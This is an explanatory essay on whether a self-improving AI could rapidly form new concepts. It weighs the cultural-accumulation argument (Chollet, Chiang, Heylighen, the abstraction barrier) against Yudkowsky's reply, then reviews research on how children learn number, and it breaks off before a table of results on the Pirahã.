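# Could a self-improving AI form new concepts quickly? The argument from the cultural history of ideas

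## The intelligence explosion and the question about concepts

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to build better AI, which is better still at building AI, and the cycle speeds up until it produces machines far more capable than humans. One objection, the cultural-accumulation argument, starts from the history of ideas. Large communities took centuries to arrive at concepts such as number, force and angular momentum. Some critics infer that a machine that rapidly improved its own design would still not make rapid conceptual advances, because concepts come out of long social histories and a faster or better individual mind would not produce them quickly.

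### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good reasoned in three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

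The last step compresses some reasoning that the philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out in *The Singularity* (2010). Suppose people build a machine more intelligent than themselves. That machine will be better than people at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same holds for its successor.

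Chalmers recast the argument with three premises. There will be AI of human level; soon after, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human; and soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. "Soon after" means within decades, which Chalmers chose as a conservative figure. Each premise includes the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using its capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to ban the research.

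A shortage of concepts would differ from the defeaters that Chalmers sets aside. If better machines depended on ideas that nobody yet had, and a more intelligent designer found such ideas no faster than people do, then the designer would lack the capacity to build those machines. Chalmers allows that the line between a missing capacity and unfavourable circumstances is blurry. Still, the cultural-accumulation argument, if it works, counts against his premises themselves, and his qualification about defeaters does not answer it.

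Good did consider where the ideas would come from. Good wrote that building the first ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, and proposed a theory of the brain for that purpose. Later machines would be designed by other machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Good took for granted that they would devise new principles, and this follows from Good's definition, since devising principles is an intellectual activity. But the definition compares the machine with one person at a time, however clever. If whole communities form new concepts over generations, a machine could be better at forming them than any individual and still be slow. More recent definitions are more demanding. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), defines a superintelligent system as one that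 outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years.

### Self-improvement and takeoff

In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to make better AI, which in turn is better at making AI. The philosopher Toby Ord describes it as a chain in which one system creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) deliberately defines it broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all the work, where the AI builds an entirely new system instead of editing its own files, and where the gains quickly fizzle out. By that definition, the process has already begun in a small way. Ord's examples include AI that found better algorithms for training neural networks and AI that helps to write the code of new AI systems.

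Other researchers define recursive improvement more narrowly. A survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), *What Improves, Who Drives It*, separates an AI system from its "improver", the mechanism that proposes, evaluates and selects changes to the system. The survey calls improvement "recursive" only if it extends to the improver. A system that keeps getting better at programming while its improver applies the same fixed procedure does not meet this definition.

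An intelligence explosion, then, is recursive self-improvement that speeds up as it goes and soon yields AI far beyond human ability. Chalmers distinguishes it from a speed explosion, in which machines merely run faster, and counts a gain in speed alone as no gain in intelligence. The two could also occur together. Suppose that two years of work, as the machine experiences them, are enough for it to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The first round takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next six months, and the whole endless series adds up to four:

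2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

After ten rounds, about a day and a half would remain before the four-year mark, and the machine would be roughly a thousand times as fast as the first and 2.6 times as intelligent. Physical limits would stop the series somewhere, but Chalmers argues that it might stop far above human capacity.

Takeoff speed is the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. Writers define fast and slow differently. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the usages, reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, used economic growth instead, calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In Ajeya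 Cotra's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the classic "fast" view is that vastly superhuman AI arrives within months of the full automation of AI research, and even the "slow" view is that the world is transformed within years. A workable convention is to call a takeoff fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years to decades, though both are short compared with the history of a concept such as number.

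### What a concept is

A concept is a reusable mental or formal unit, such as "prime number" or "momentum", that lets its user sort cases, draw inferences and build further concepts. The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example of birds. A person with the concept can classify an animal on the lawn as a bird, infer that it may fly off, and store a newly learned fact, such as that birds have feathers, for later use. Momentum, which is mass multiplied by velocity, works in the same way but is further removed from what we perceive. Physicists can use it to put a slow lorry and a fast car in the same class and to infer that in a collision one body gains the momentum the other loses. They also built the concept of angular momentum on it.

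Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three positions: concepts are mental representations, abilities (such as telling cats from non-cats and drawing certain inferences about cats), or abstract objects that are the meanings of words. If we define concepts by their use, we don't have to choose among these positions. We can also apply the definition to a machine without first deciding whether the machine has a mind, much as Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

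### Learning, recombining, forming

People use "she has a new concept" to describe three quite different events, and much of the dispute about AI depends on which one they mean.

A child who learns the word "prime" learns a concept that is new to the child but that mathematicians have had since antiquity. The teacher explains that a prime is a whole number greater than 1 that no whole number divides exactly except 1 and itself, and the child works out that 7 is prime and 9 is not. Someone long ago singled out this idea from all the other things one might say about numbers, and the child also benefits from that choice without having to make it.

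Recombination makes something new from existing concepts without adding to the stock of basic ones. Probably few people have ever thought of the concept "smaller than a microwave and red", but anyone who knows the words can immediately tell that it covers a tomato and not a fire engine. The concept is almost useless, because learning that an object fits it tells you nothing else about the object. Useless combinations like this are plentiful, since a thousand simple properties can form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples. "Prime" is also a combination by definition, but a very fruitful one, because every whole number above 1 is either prime or a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from their order. A computer can list combinations very quickly, but that doesn't mean it can quickly pick out the useful ones.

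The first use of negative numbers is an example of forming a new concept. Someone who thinks of a number as an answer to "how many?" has no idea of a number below zero, and adding more counting numbers will not produce one. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *History of Negative Numbers*, Euclid's books on number, from about 300 BCE, contain no sign of negative numbers. They appear in a Chinese work, *The Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, written between about 100 BCE and 50 CE, in the chapter on simultaneous equations. The usual way to solve such equations is to subtract one from another until an unknown is eliminated, which can require subtracting a larger quantity from a smaller one. The Chinese used red rods for positive coefficients and black rods for negative ones, with rules for handling both. In India, Brahmagupta later stated rules for "fortunes" (positive numbers)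 and "debts" (negative numbers), including the rule that a debt multiplied by a debt is a fortune. NRICH's *The History of Negative Numbers* reproduces these rules.

However, modern mathematicians can define −3 from counting numbers. They take the pair (2, 5), read it as "2 take away 5", and treat two pairs (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) as the same number whenever *a* + *d* = *b* + *c*, so (2, 5) and (0, 3) both stand for −3. This construction came many centuries after the rods and uses ideas about pairs and sameness that the early calculators had not worked out. "New concept" therefore has two senses. In the strict sense, a concept is new if its maker could not have defined it by combining the concepts they already had. In the looser sense, it is new if nobody had found it useful before. Negative numbers were certainly new in the looser sense, but whether they were new in the strict sense depends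 on which concepts we count the calculators as already having.

The strict sense also raises a puzzle about learning in general. If people learned concepts only by rearranging old ones, they could never think anything that the old ones could not already express. Some philosophers reply that a mind can introduce a new symbol and give it a role, and so a content, that no combination of the old symbols had. The psychologist Susan Carey has a detailed account of this kind to explain how children learn the natural numbers.

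### Cumulative culture and the concept stock

The microwave oven in the example depends on a long series of earlier discoveries and inventions. It heats food with a magnetron, a vacuum tube that engineers developed for radar during the Second World War. Radar grew out of radio, and radio out of James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetic waves, from the 1860s. The steel, the glass plate and the copper wire have longer histories. One person alone in open country, with ore, sand and a lifetime to work, would not produce an oven. Even an electrical engineer who could design the circuit would not know how to smelt the copper.

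Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that people pass on and improve over generations, until no individual could have invented the whole alone. It gives a community a concept stock, which is all the concepts, notations, methods and tools available to its members at a given time. The stock limits what people can think of even when they are idly combining concepts. Nobody in 1800 could have thought "smaller than a microwave and red", however intelligent they were.

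There is little doubt that people inherit most of their concepts. A bolder claim is that culture has also shaped those concepts, through a kind of selection that keeps the forms most useful for thinking. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has argued that some tools of thinking are "cognitive gadgets" shaped in this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the case studies as suggestive but rigorous work on the question as still in its infancy. The cultural-accumulation argument can hold without the bolder claim, but it does require that concepts took a long time to develop for reasons that would also slow a machine down.

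### Three questions

"Could a self-improving AI form new concepts quickly?" conflates three questions that differ in what the machine starts with and how far it has to go.

*Could an AI with no human inheritance reach human concepts quickly?* Such a system would have no textbooks and no language. It might have a record of the planets' nightly positions, or the rules of a game and the chance to play, and it would have to discover for itself what people discovered over many generations. The cultural-accumulation argument applies most directly to this case, because the machine would have to reach the same concepts from the same starting point.

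*Could an AI trained on human writing acquire human concepts quickly?* Such an AI is closer to the child in the classroom. The time it took to discover a concept is a poor guide to the time it takes to learn one; a pupil can master negative numbers in a few weeks. To apply to this AI, the argument needs the further premise that people also inherit something that writing leaves out, without which the words do not amount to the concepts.

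An intelligence explosion might depend on whether an AI trained on human writing could quickly go beyond human concepts, if building better machines requires ideas that nobody has had yet. The history of science is again relevant, but now as evidence about pace, since the machine would start from everything people have written down and could work in many copies at once. A separate worry is that it could not go beyond human concepts at all. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier, the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts cannot discover new ones from raw data. Even without such a barrier, a machine might be slow to form new concepts if the time goes into experiment, argument and gradually sorting good ideas from bad.

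## The argument and its strongest versions

Critics have put the cultural-accumulation argument in several ways. In full, it needs four premises:

1. Human conceptual ability consists largely of concepts and tools that people inherit from their culture.
2. Such concepts and tools arise only through long social processes, in which many people propose, use, criticise and revise them.
3. Nothing could speed those processes up greatly.
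4. Self-improvement needs new concepts of this kind, and better code or hardware does not supply them.

The conclusion is that fast self-improvement does not bring fast conceptual advance. A machine might rewrite its own code every week and still go decades without a new idea as important as momentum or negative numbers. Self-improvement would then slow down, because it needs such ideas.

### What each premise contributes

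Suppose premise 1 is false, and people's ability to think abstractly comes mostly from the brain they are born with. Concepts that depend on culture would still take a long time to appear, but they would be a small part of conceptual ability. A machine with a better design could surpass people in the rest.

Premise 2 depends on the word "only". People did arrive at number and force through long social processes, but this does not show that a much more able mind would have to do the same, because no such mind has tried. People also spent some of that time on things unrelated to the difficulty of the ideas. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had needed to farm, hunt or gather to survive, even with every earlier textbook to hand. If an able enough mind could find such concepts alone, the long history would reflect people's circumstances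 and provide little evidence about machines.

Without premise 3, the concepts could still need a community, but a community of machines might be enough. Three centuries of proposal and criticism would take less than four months at a thousand times the human pace, but thirty years at ten times the pace, which is slow by the usual convention for takeoff speed. The argument therefore has to establish a limit on the speed-up, which requires more than showing that some steps take time.

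Premise 4 claims that better code or hardware does not supply new concepts, and that self-improvement needs them. If the first claim were false, the conclusion would be false. If the second were false, the conclusion could still be true, but it would no longer count against an intelligence explosion, because machines could become far more capable by recombining and refining what people already know.

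Much also depends on what we count as self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues distinguish changes to an AI's code and hardware, which they compare to genetic evolution, from a "memetic" kind, which they compare to culture. In the memetic kind, AI systems produce proofs, software tools, papers and notes that later systems reuse to save effort. A machine that improves itself this way is building its own stock of concepts. Someone who holds premise 4 can reply that this is just the slow social process again, but then the argument depends entirely on premise 3.

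### Intelligence as part of a larger system

Three critics reached the conclusion, or one close to it, from the idea that intelligence is not contained in a single head. One is the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, whose *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) argues against Chalmers's account of the singularity. Heylighen holds a situated and embodied view of cognition, in which intelligence arises from a dense, continual exchange between a body and its surroundings. He concludes that intelligence could not arise in a closed system, which has no such exchange. He does expect superhuman intelligence, but only in distributed form, as a self-organizing network of people, computers and other technologies that he calls the "Global Brain".

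This version relies on the part of premise 4 about code and hardware, and on a variant of premise 2 in which the network replaces the individual. It does not use premise 3. A network of people and machines might become more intelligent slowly or quickly, and the need for contact with the world doesn't determine which. The objection also doesn't apply to an AI that searches the web, runs programs and reads instruments, because such a system is not closed.

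François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, used all four premises in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) quoted the essay at length and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI. Chollet's central claim is that human intelligence is "largely externalized", residing in books, computers, mathematics and science more than in brains. He argues that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read, and met few of the challenges that develop a modern mind. He adds that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence.

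Chollet infers that a better brain would achieve little on its own, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt does not make a factory produce more. He argues that civilisation as a whole may one day build an AI more intelligent than any person, but that this AI, like any person, would be unable to build something greater than itself.

For premise 3, Chollet appeals to systems that already improve themselves. Better factory robots help to make better factory robots, and a larger empire has more means to expand. Such systems run into bottlenecks and provoke resistance, and Chollet says their progress is linear or flattens out. Science is the closest example. Chollet says that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, and that the growing burden of education pushes each researcher into a narrower field. This is weak evidence for a limit on speed, because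 it depends on a judgement of how much one half-century's physics is worth compared with another's, and it extrapolates from human researchers to machines that might not share their handicaps.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made a related argument in *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter*, a 2021 essay in *The New Yorker*. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes the essay as a case against the idea that programs could go on designing better versions of themselves without end. Chiang accepts that recursive self-improvement happens, but says it happens "at the level of human civilization as a whole". *Until Its Time Comes*, an essay written in reply, quotes this line and broadly agrees with it.

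Chiang's examples are tools for thinking. Arabic numerals make multiplication much easier than Roman numerals do, but we wouldn't say they make their users more intelligent. Calculus helped Newton less than it helped everyone who learned it afterwards. Chiang also discusses the compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a computer can run. A good compiler can translate its own source code to produce a faster version of itself, but this works only once, and somebody still has to think of the next improvement.

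The numerals and the calculus support premises 1 and 2, and the compiler supports premise 4. Chiang does not say why a civilisation has to consist of people. One program is not a civilisation, but a million copies that read one another's results and keep a common library have some of the features that make a civilisation productive. Genewein and colleagues note that such a group could grow quickly by starting more copies and could communicate at far higher bandwidth than people do. They leave open whether near-identical copies would complement one another as human specialists do. If they would, Chiang's argument needs premise 3 as much as Chollet's does.

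### The abstraction barrier

The strongest recent version of the argument is the abstraction barrier, a supposed limit on AI trained mainly on human writing, as current systems are. Genewein and colleagues grant that current models are excellent at absorbing and recombining human concepts. They suspect that models master benchmarks so quickly because people defined the problems and can check the answers. If so, it would be a mistake to expect AI to surpass human understanding as quickly as it has caught up. They think models lack a way to discover a concept such as force or causality from scratch. Models learn these concepts from people, who extracted them from the world by slowly proposing and testing ideas.

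Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model that underlies a chatbot, on as much text as such models get today, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity or quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism. Because the amount of text stays the same, nobody could blame a failure on too little training.

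However, the thought experiment takes away observations as well as concepts. Text from before Newton lacks the evidence behind the later theories, such as the small unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit and the colours of light that hot bodies give off. People needed new instruments and time to make those observations. Newton's *Principia* (1687) and the final form of general relativity (1915) are 228 years apart, and no reader in 1680 could have arrived at general relativity by reasoning alone. If the model failed, we would not know whether it could not form concepts or merely lacked data and time.

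Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested a narrower test, which Genewein and colleagues quote. Researchers would give an AI the information Einstein had in the early 1900s and see whether it arrives at general relativity. This test removes most of the shortage of data. In 2025 Hassabis said that AI clearly could not do this yet. Researchers have begun to build similar, smaller tests.

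Genewein and colleagues classify novelty using three levels of creativity from the philosopher Margaret Boden. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new things within an existing space of ideas, such as a new move in an old game. Transformative creativity creates a new space of ideas, as quantum theory did. Genewein and colleagues argue that AI's achievements so far, including its new proofs, belong mostly to the first two levels. On this account, AI could keep breaking records in mathematics without getting closer to transformative creativity.

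The hypothesis is hard to refute unless someone says in advance what would count as a new space. Negative numbers, for example, could count as an extension of the rules for counting rods or as a new idea of what a number is. If people decide only after seeing what a machine has done, they can always classify its work as an extension of an existing space.

For the limit on speed, Genewein and colleagues rely on physics, where Chollet relied on a trend. What they call the "Embodied Bottleneck" is the need to test new concepts, and the rules for using them, against the physical world. An AI may think of a new law at digital speed, but confirming it takes an experiment. They list three sources of delay:

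- Some processes, such as chemical reactions, run at a fixed rate.
- Moving matter around takes time.
- Living organisms and the weather are too complex for anyone to simulate precisely over long periods, so researchers must watch the real thing.

They conclude that if the barrier proves critical, it could limit the growth of intelligence to the pace of empirical science, however quickly computing power grows.

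This is a better defence of premise 3 than an appeal to the past, because the delays would affect any mind. But it covers only some concepts. Testing a new idea in chip-making requires a factory, while testing a new way to train a neural network requires a computer run, which can be long and expensive but does not depend on anything growing or reacting. Genewein and colleagues themselves apply the bottleneck to improvements in hardware. Even where reaction rates are fixed, the pace of a whole science also depends on how many experiments researchers run in parallel and how well they choose them.

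The case for the barrier depends on all four premises, in forms that someone could test. Genewein and colleagues list the barrier among the open research questions, without asserting that it exists, and give two possible ways past it. Large groups of AIs might far exceed human ability even if no single AI did, and learning through interaction with the world might remove the barrier directly.

### Does the barrier need an experiencing agent?

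Genewein and colleagues credit the hypothesis to Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's fourteen authors, and ground it in Lerchner's argument about consciousness. Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, argues that computation is a description that people apply to physical processes and is not part of those processes. Imagine a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. With one key for reading them, the voltages are a melody; with another, they are the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices. Nothing in the device picks out the right reading. According to Lerchner, only a "mapmaker" can do that, meaning an active agent that has experiences. (The paper carries a statement that it does not represent the views of Lerchner's employer, Google DeepMind, as PPC Land's *google deepmind researcher argues ai can never be conscious* (2026) reports.)

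Lerchner's account of concepts follows from this. To form the concept "red", an agent experiences many red things, filters out the differences and keeps a stable core. A computer program can also group similar data and locate the centre of the group. Lerchner denies that the result is a genuine concept, since there is no experience of red to hold the group together. The order of dependence is therefore:

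physics → consciousness → concepts → computation

A machine that only computes has just the symbols at the end of the chain and cannot recover the earlier steps from them. If this is right, the machine has symbols for other people's concepts but no concepts of its own.

It doesn't follow that the machine would fail at any task. Lerchner allows for artificial general intelligence that is highly capable and has no experiences, and writes that AI already flawlessly imitates the rules for recombining concepts. His conclusion is about what goes on inside the machine, so it would take a further step to establish the abstraction barrier, which is a claim about what the machine could achieve.

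That step depends on an ambiguity in the word "concept". If having a concept requires experience, a machine without experience has no concepts, but it might still sort cases, draw inferences and design better chips just as well without them. For self-improvement, the sense that matters is a reusable unit that does these jobs, and Lerchner has given no reason why a machine could not form a new concept in that sense.

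John Searle, who argued that running the right program is not enough for having a mind, observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. But "a simulated calculator is a real calculator", as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) puts it, because calculating is the same achievement in silicon, gears or living tissue. Consciousness may be like the rainstorm, but finding a new concept looks more like calculation, since it produces a definition, theory or design that other people can use without knowing how it felt to discover it.

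A defender of Lerchner could answer that an agent uses experience to pick out which differences in the world are worth noticing. A living thing has needs, and those needs determine what matters to it in its surroundings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026), which traces Lerchner's main claims back through Searle and others, develops a similar thought about metabolism and significance. A machine does need some way to select useful concepts from the countless useless ones. But it can also select them using feedback, such as a failed prediction or a bridge design that collapses under test, without feeling anything. If such feedback is scarce or slow, the barrier is the shortage of feedback rather than a lack of experience.

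We can state the barrier without assuming an agent that has experiences. A model that learns by predicting human writing picks up the distinctions people have drawn, because those distinctions help it predict. A distinction that nobody has drawn leaves little trace in the text, and training does little to make the model learn it. Experiments on AI systems could confirm or refute this hypothesis about the training method.

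The restated version also makes better sense of the remedy that Genewein and colleagues propose, which is to let AI learn from raw sensor data and from acting in the world. On Lerchner's premise, this could not produce genuine concepts. Lerchner grants that sensors let a robot connect its symbols to the right things outside, but insists that the controller still only shuffles symbols. Bishop and Nasuto recall that Searle gave the same answer to people who wanted to put a program inside a robot, saying that the camera just feeds in more symbols. Anyone who thinks interactive learning could break the barrier has already given up the premise about experience, at least as a premise about ability. The barrier then becomes a limit on one way of building AI and no longer applies to computers as such.

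### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky set out only to show that Chollet's arguments do not rule out an intelligence explosion, not to prove that one will happen. The reply predates Chiang's essay and the abstraction barrier by years, but several of its points apply to them.

One of Yudkowsky's own examples supports premise 1. Someone in 1517 who was shown the design of an air conditioner could not have recognised it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Yudkowsky uses the example to show how far one kind of mind might surpass another. But brains did not change between 1517 and 2017, so the difference must come from the stock of concepts people had built up. The real disagreement with Chollet is therefore about whether a machine could build up such a stock quickly.

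**General intelligence.** Chollet had argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and cited the "no free lunch" theorem: averaged over all possible problems, no method of solving them beats chance. Yudkowsky answers that this average includes worlds with no patterns in them, and we don't live in one. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased, illustrates the point. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the probability of heads on the next flip is

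(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives heads a probability of about two thirds. It uses no prior information about the coin, yet after a few hundred flips it predicts nearly as well as someone who knew the bias from the start. In that sense it is more general than a fixed guess, and a person is more general than the rule.

Neither Chiang nor Genewein and colleagues use the theorem, so the reply does not directly answer their arguments. But the example does contain a small abstraction barrier. If the coin alternates heads and tails forever, the rule settles on a probability of one half. It cannot represent alternation, and more flips or a faster computer would not help, though a person sees the pattern almost at once. The rule considers too few patterns. A better-designed learner can consider more without belonging to any culture, which counts against premise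 4. This does not show how far better design can go. The most general learner Yudkowsky describes, Solomonoff induction, considers every pattern that a computer program could generate, and he calls it utterly intractable.

**Dependence on an environment.** Chollet asked whether a human brain could learn to run an octopus's body, and pointed to children raised outside human culture. Yudkowsky replies that evolution had no reason to prepare children for life without other people, so their failure to develop normally doesn't show how much information culture supplies, or that a designer couldn't build that information in. He notes that engineers have built things evolution never gave animals, such as wheels and steel frames. He accepts that a learner needs some experience, but says this might mean three days or three decades.

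This point applies most widely, both to Heylighen, who says a closed system needs contact with the world but not how much, and to anyone who reads "people needed centuries" as "centuries are necessary". It applies less to Genewein and colleagues, because they name physical processes that take time. But they do not estimate how many such experiments self-improvement would need or how long each would last, so the bottleneck they describe could be anywhere from minor to prohibitive.

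Chollet argues that if intelligence conferred great power, people with extraordinary IQs would solve the great open problems and take over the world. Yudkowsky replies that all human brains share one design, so we can learn little about what other designs could do from the differences between people, just as we couldn't learn what humans can do by studying the cleverest chimpanzee. This is a fair reply, but it does little to weaken Chiang's account of cognitive tools or the abstraction barrier, since neither depends on how much people differ.

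**Individuals and civilisations.** Yudkowsky thinks Chollet assumes that no single agent can get much further on a problem than civilisation has. Chess and Go are counterexamples. People had studied Go for many generations when AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, surpassed them in three days. Yudkowsky adds that Garry Kasparov once won a game against thousands of people who coordinated their moves online.

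The Kasparov game shows that a crowd can use its brains inefficiently, which is evidence against Chiang's confidence in the collective. It is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Kasparov had inherited the same chess theory as his opponents. AlphaGo Zero is a better case against Chiang and Heylighen, since it inherited no Go theory and had little contact with anything outside the game. It is a weaker case against the abstraction barrier. The rules of Go defined exactly what a move was and who had won, so Genewein and colleagues can class the result as exploration of a space that people had made.

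Chollet claimed that science advances at a steady, linear pace. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially, and he blames human institutions for much of the slowness of recent science. The comparison with the economy is weak, because growing output may simply reflect growing effort. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that maintaining the historical rate of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Chollet also wrote in 2017 that mathematics was not advancing significantly faster than in 1920. That claim is harder to defend now, since Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that generated hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

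Yudkowsky's point about education also applies to Chiang's argument. Each new person has to learn everything from the beginning, while one computer can copy what another has learned. Copying would remove one reason a human civilisation takes so long to build on new concepts, though it would not create the concepts themselves.

**Brains as a bottleneck.** Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but have ordinary access to computers and can do no new experiments in physics or biology. Their computer experiments would still take time to run, so progress might be 50 times faster instead of 1,000. The figure of 50 is a guess, but at that pace a century of progress would take two years, so the kind of delay that Genewein and colleagues describe could be real and still allow a fast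 takeoff.

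## How an abstract concept is built, in a child and in history

Premises 1 and 2 are claims about people, so research on people can test them. The concept of whole numbers is the best-studied case. Psychologists can watch children acquire it and can compare people who count with adults who never learned to. Susan Carey (2004), in *Bootstrapping & the origin of concepts*, calls the way children learn it "bootstrapping", meaning learning that produces a more powerful way of representing things than any the learner started with.

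### How a child comes to understand "five"

Before they can speak, infants have at least two ways of dealing with quantity. One represents amounts approximately, and how well infants can use it to tell two amounts apart depends on their ratio. Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed seven-month-olds arrays of dots until they got bored, then changed the number. The infants could tell 8 dots from 16 and 16 from 32, but not 8 from 12 or 16 from 24. Adults still have this system. Carey says that if you try to make 28 taps as fast as you can, saying "the" with each tap so that you can't count, you may produce anything from 14 taps to 40.

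The other system tracks individual objects, using one mental symbol for each. Carey's laboratory let infants of 10 to 14 months watch objects go into a box they could reach into but not see into. When three objects went in, the infants kept reaching until they had taken out three. When four went in, they did not search persistently for the rest after finding two, or even one. The approximate system should easily tell four from one, so the infants must have been using a different system, which can hold only three objects.

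Neither system can represent exactly fifteen. The approximate system cannot tell 24 from 25, and so it hides the fact that each whole number is one more than the last. The object system has no symbols for numbers at all. Carey thinks children get from there to the whole numbers in four steps:

1. At about two, a child learns to recite "one, two, three, four, five" much as she learns "eeny, meeny, miney, mo". She may touch objects as she recites, but the words have only an order and no meanings.
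2. She learns what "one" means. Asked for one penny, she hands over one. Asked for two, three or five, she grabs a bunch, and the bunch for "five" is no bigger than the bunch for "two". This stage lasts six to nine months.
3. She learns "two", and some months later "three". Some children also learn "four" this way. Carey suggests that children learn these words as they learn "a" and "some", with help from the object system.
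4. She notices that moving one word along the list goes with adding one thing to the set. From the few cases she knows, she infers a general rule: if a number word refers to sets of *n* things, the next word refers to sets of *n* + 1.

The last step changes how the child behaves. An experimenter asks a child for four things, has the child check by counting, and asks for any mistake to be corrected. A child who has made the inference takes things away if there are too many and adds some if there are too few. Children at the earlier stages almost always add more, even when they have just counted six.

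All this takes about a year and a half from the time the child can recite the list. The pace depends partly on the language she hears. Chinese and Japanese don't distinguish singular from plural, and children who speak them reach each stage some months later than English-speaking children, though they learn the list just as early. So children spend some of that year and a half waiting for useful clues from their language.

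Spelke describes the mechanism differently in *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (2017). She proposes that children combine the approximate number system with other systems that represent objects as members of kinds. But she also holds that children have to learn to count, slowly and with difficulty, and that some groups do not count at all.

### The charge of circularity

The philosopher Jerry Fodor posed a puzzle about how anyone can learn a truly new concept. In his view, we learn a word by guessing its meaning and testing the guess, so a child who guesses that "five" means five must already be able to think of five.

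Carey's answer relies on the memorised list. The child first knows "five" only as the word after "four" and before "six", without guessing what it means, and its place in the list later gives it a meaning. In *Precis of the origin of concepts* (Carey, 2011), she calls this "Quinian bootstrapping", after the philosopher W. V. Quine. The idea remains controversial. *Concept Innateness, Concept Continuity, and Bootstrapping* (Carey, 2011) replies to commentators, some of whom doubted that children's concepts ever change so radically, while others thought such changes were far more common than she had claimed.

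Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) raise a more specific objection in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*. They imagine three-year-old twins, Fran and Jan, who can recite the numbers up to nine, know what the first three mean, and make Carey's inference. Fran then learns ordinary counting. Jan has a "diabolic parent" who teaches her that the word after "nine" is "none", followed by "one" again. For 10 biscuits Jan says "none", and for 11 or 21 she says "one". She strictly follows the rule that one more thing takes the next word, yet she has only ten numbers, which repeat like the hours on a clock.

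The twins' story shows that the rule does not define "next". A child who infers the rule learns the whole numbers only if her list of number words already has their structure, but the inference was supposed to explain how she acquires that structure. Rips and colleagues distinguish simple counting, which stops at the last memorised word, from advanced counting, which can always go on. They say Carey takes advanced counting for granted in her account.

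Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, replies that simple counting already represents a finite part of the natural numbers. Much of this knowledge is tacit in how the child counts, such as using each word once and always in the same order. This is a good answer for the numbers up to nine. Jan also has to give up her earlier understanding that "one" means exactly one, since it now covers eleven as well. But neither point explains how Fran would know what comes after "nine", and Carey's own account requires the list to include a way to generate new words without end.

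For the cultural-accumulation argument, where the structure comes from matters more than who is right about the inference. The twins have equally good minds and reason in the same way, but only one gets the whole numbers because they were given different lists.

A child therefore borrows the words, their order, a pattern for making more of them, and the practice of pointing at each thing once from adults who use the words consistently. She supplies the two early systems, a memory for sequences, and the ability to see an analogy and generalise from it. Carey notes that anthropologists and archaeologists have found number systems without a full count list, and takes these as evidence that people built the list over centuries. She thinks they used a similar bootstrapping process, but the people who made the first lists had no finished list to learn from.

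### Adults who do not count

If the list matters as much as Carey thinks, adults without one should have trouble with exact numbers above three or so. Researchers have tested this with the Pirahã, a group of about 700 people in the Brazilian Amazon whose language has no number words. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) asked speakers to describe a growing row of spools of thread, and they all used the word *hói* for one spool. When the row shrank from ten, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word seems to mean roughly "few".

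Frank and colleagues then gave 14 adults matching tasks. An experimenter set out some spools, and the participant had to put out the same number of balloons. Caleb Everett (2013), in *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, reports a repeat of three of the tasks with 14 adults from another village. The numbers of correct trials were:

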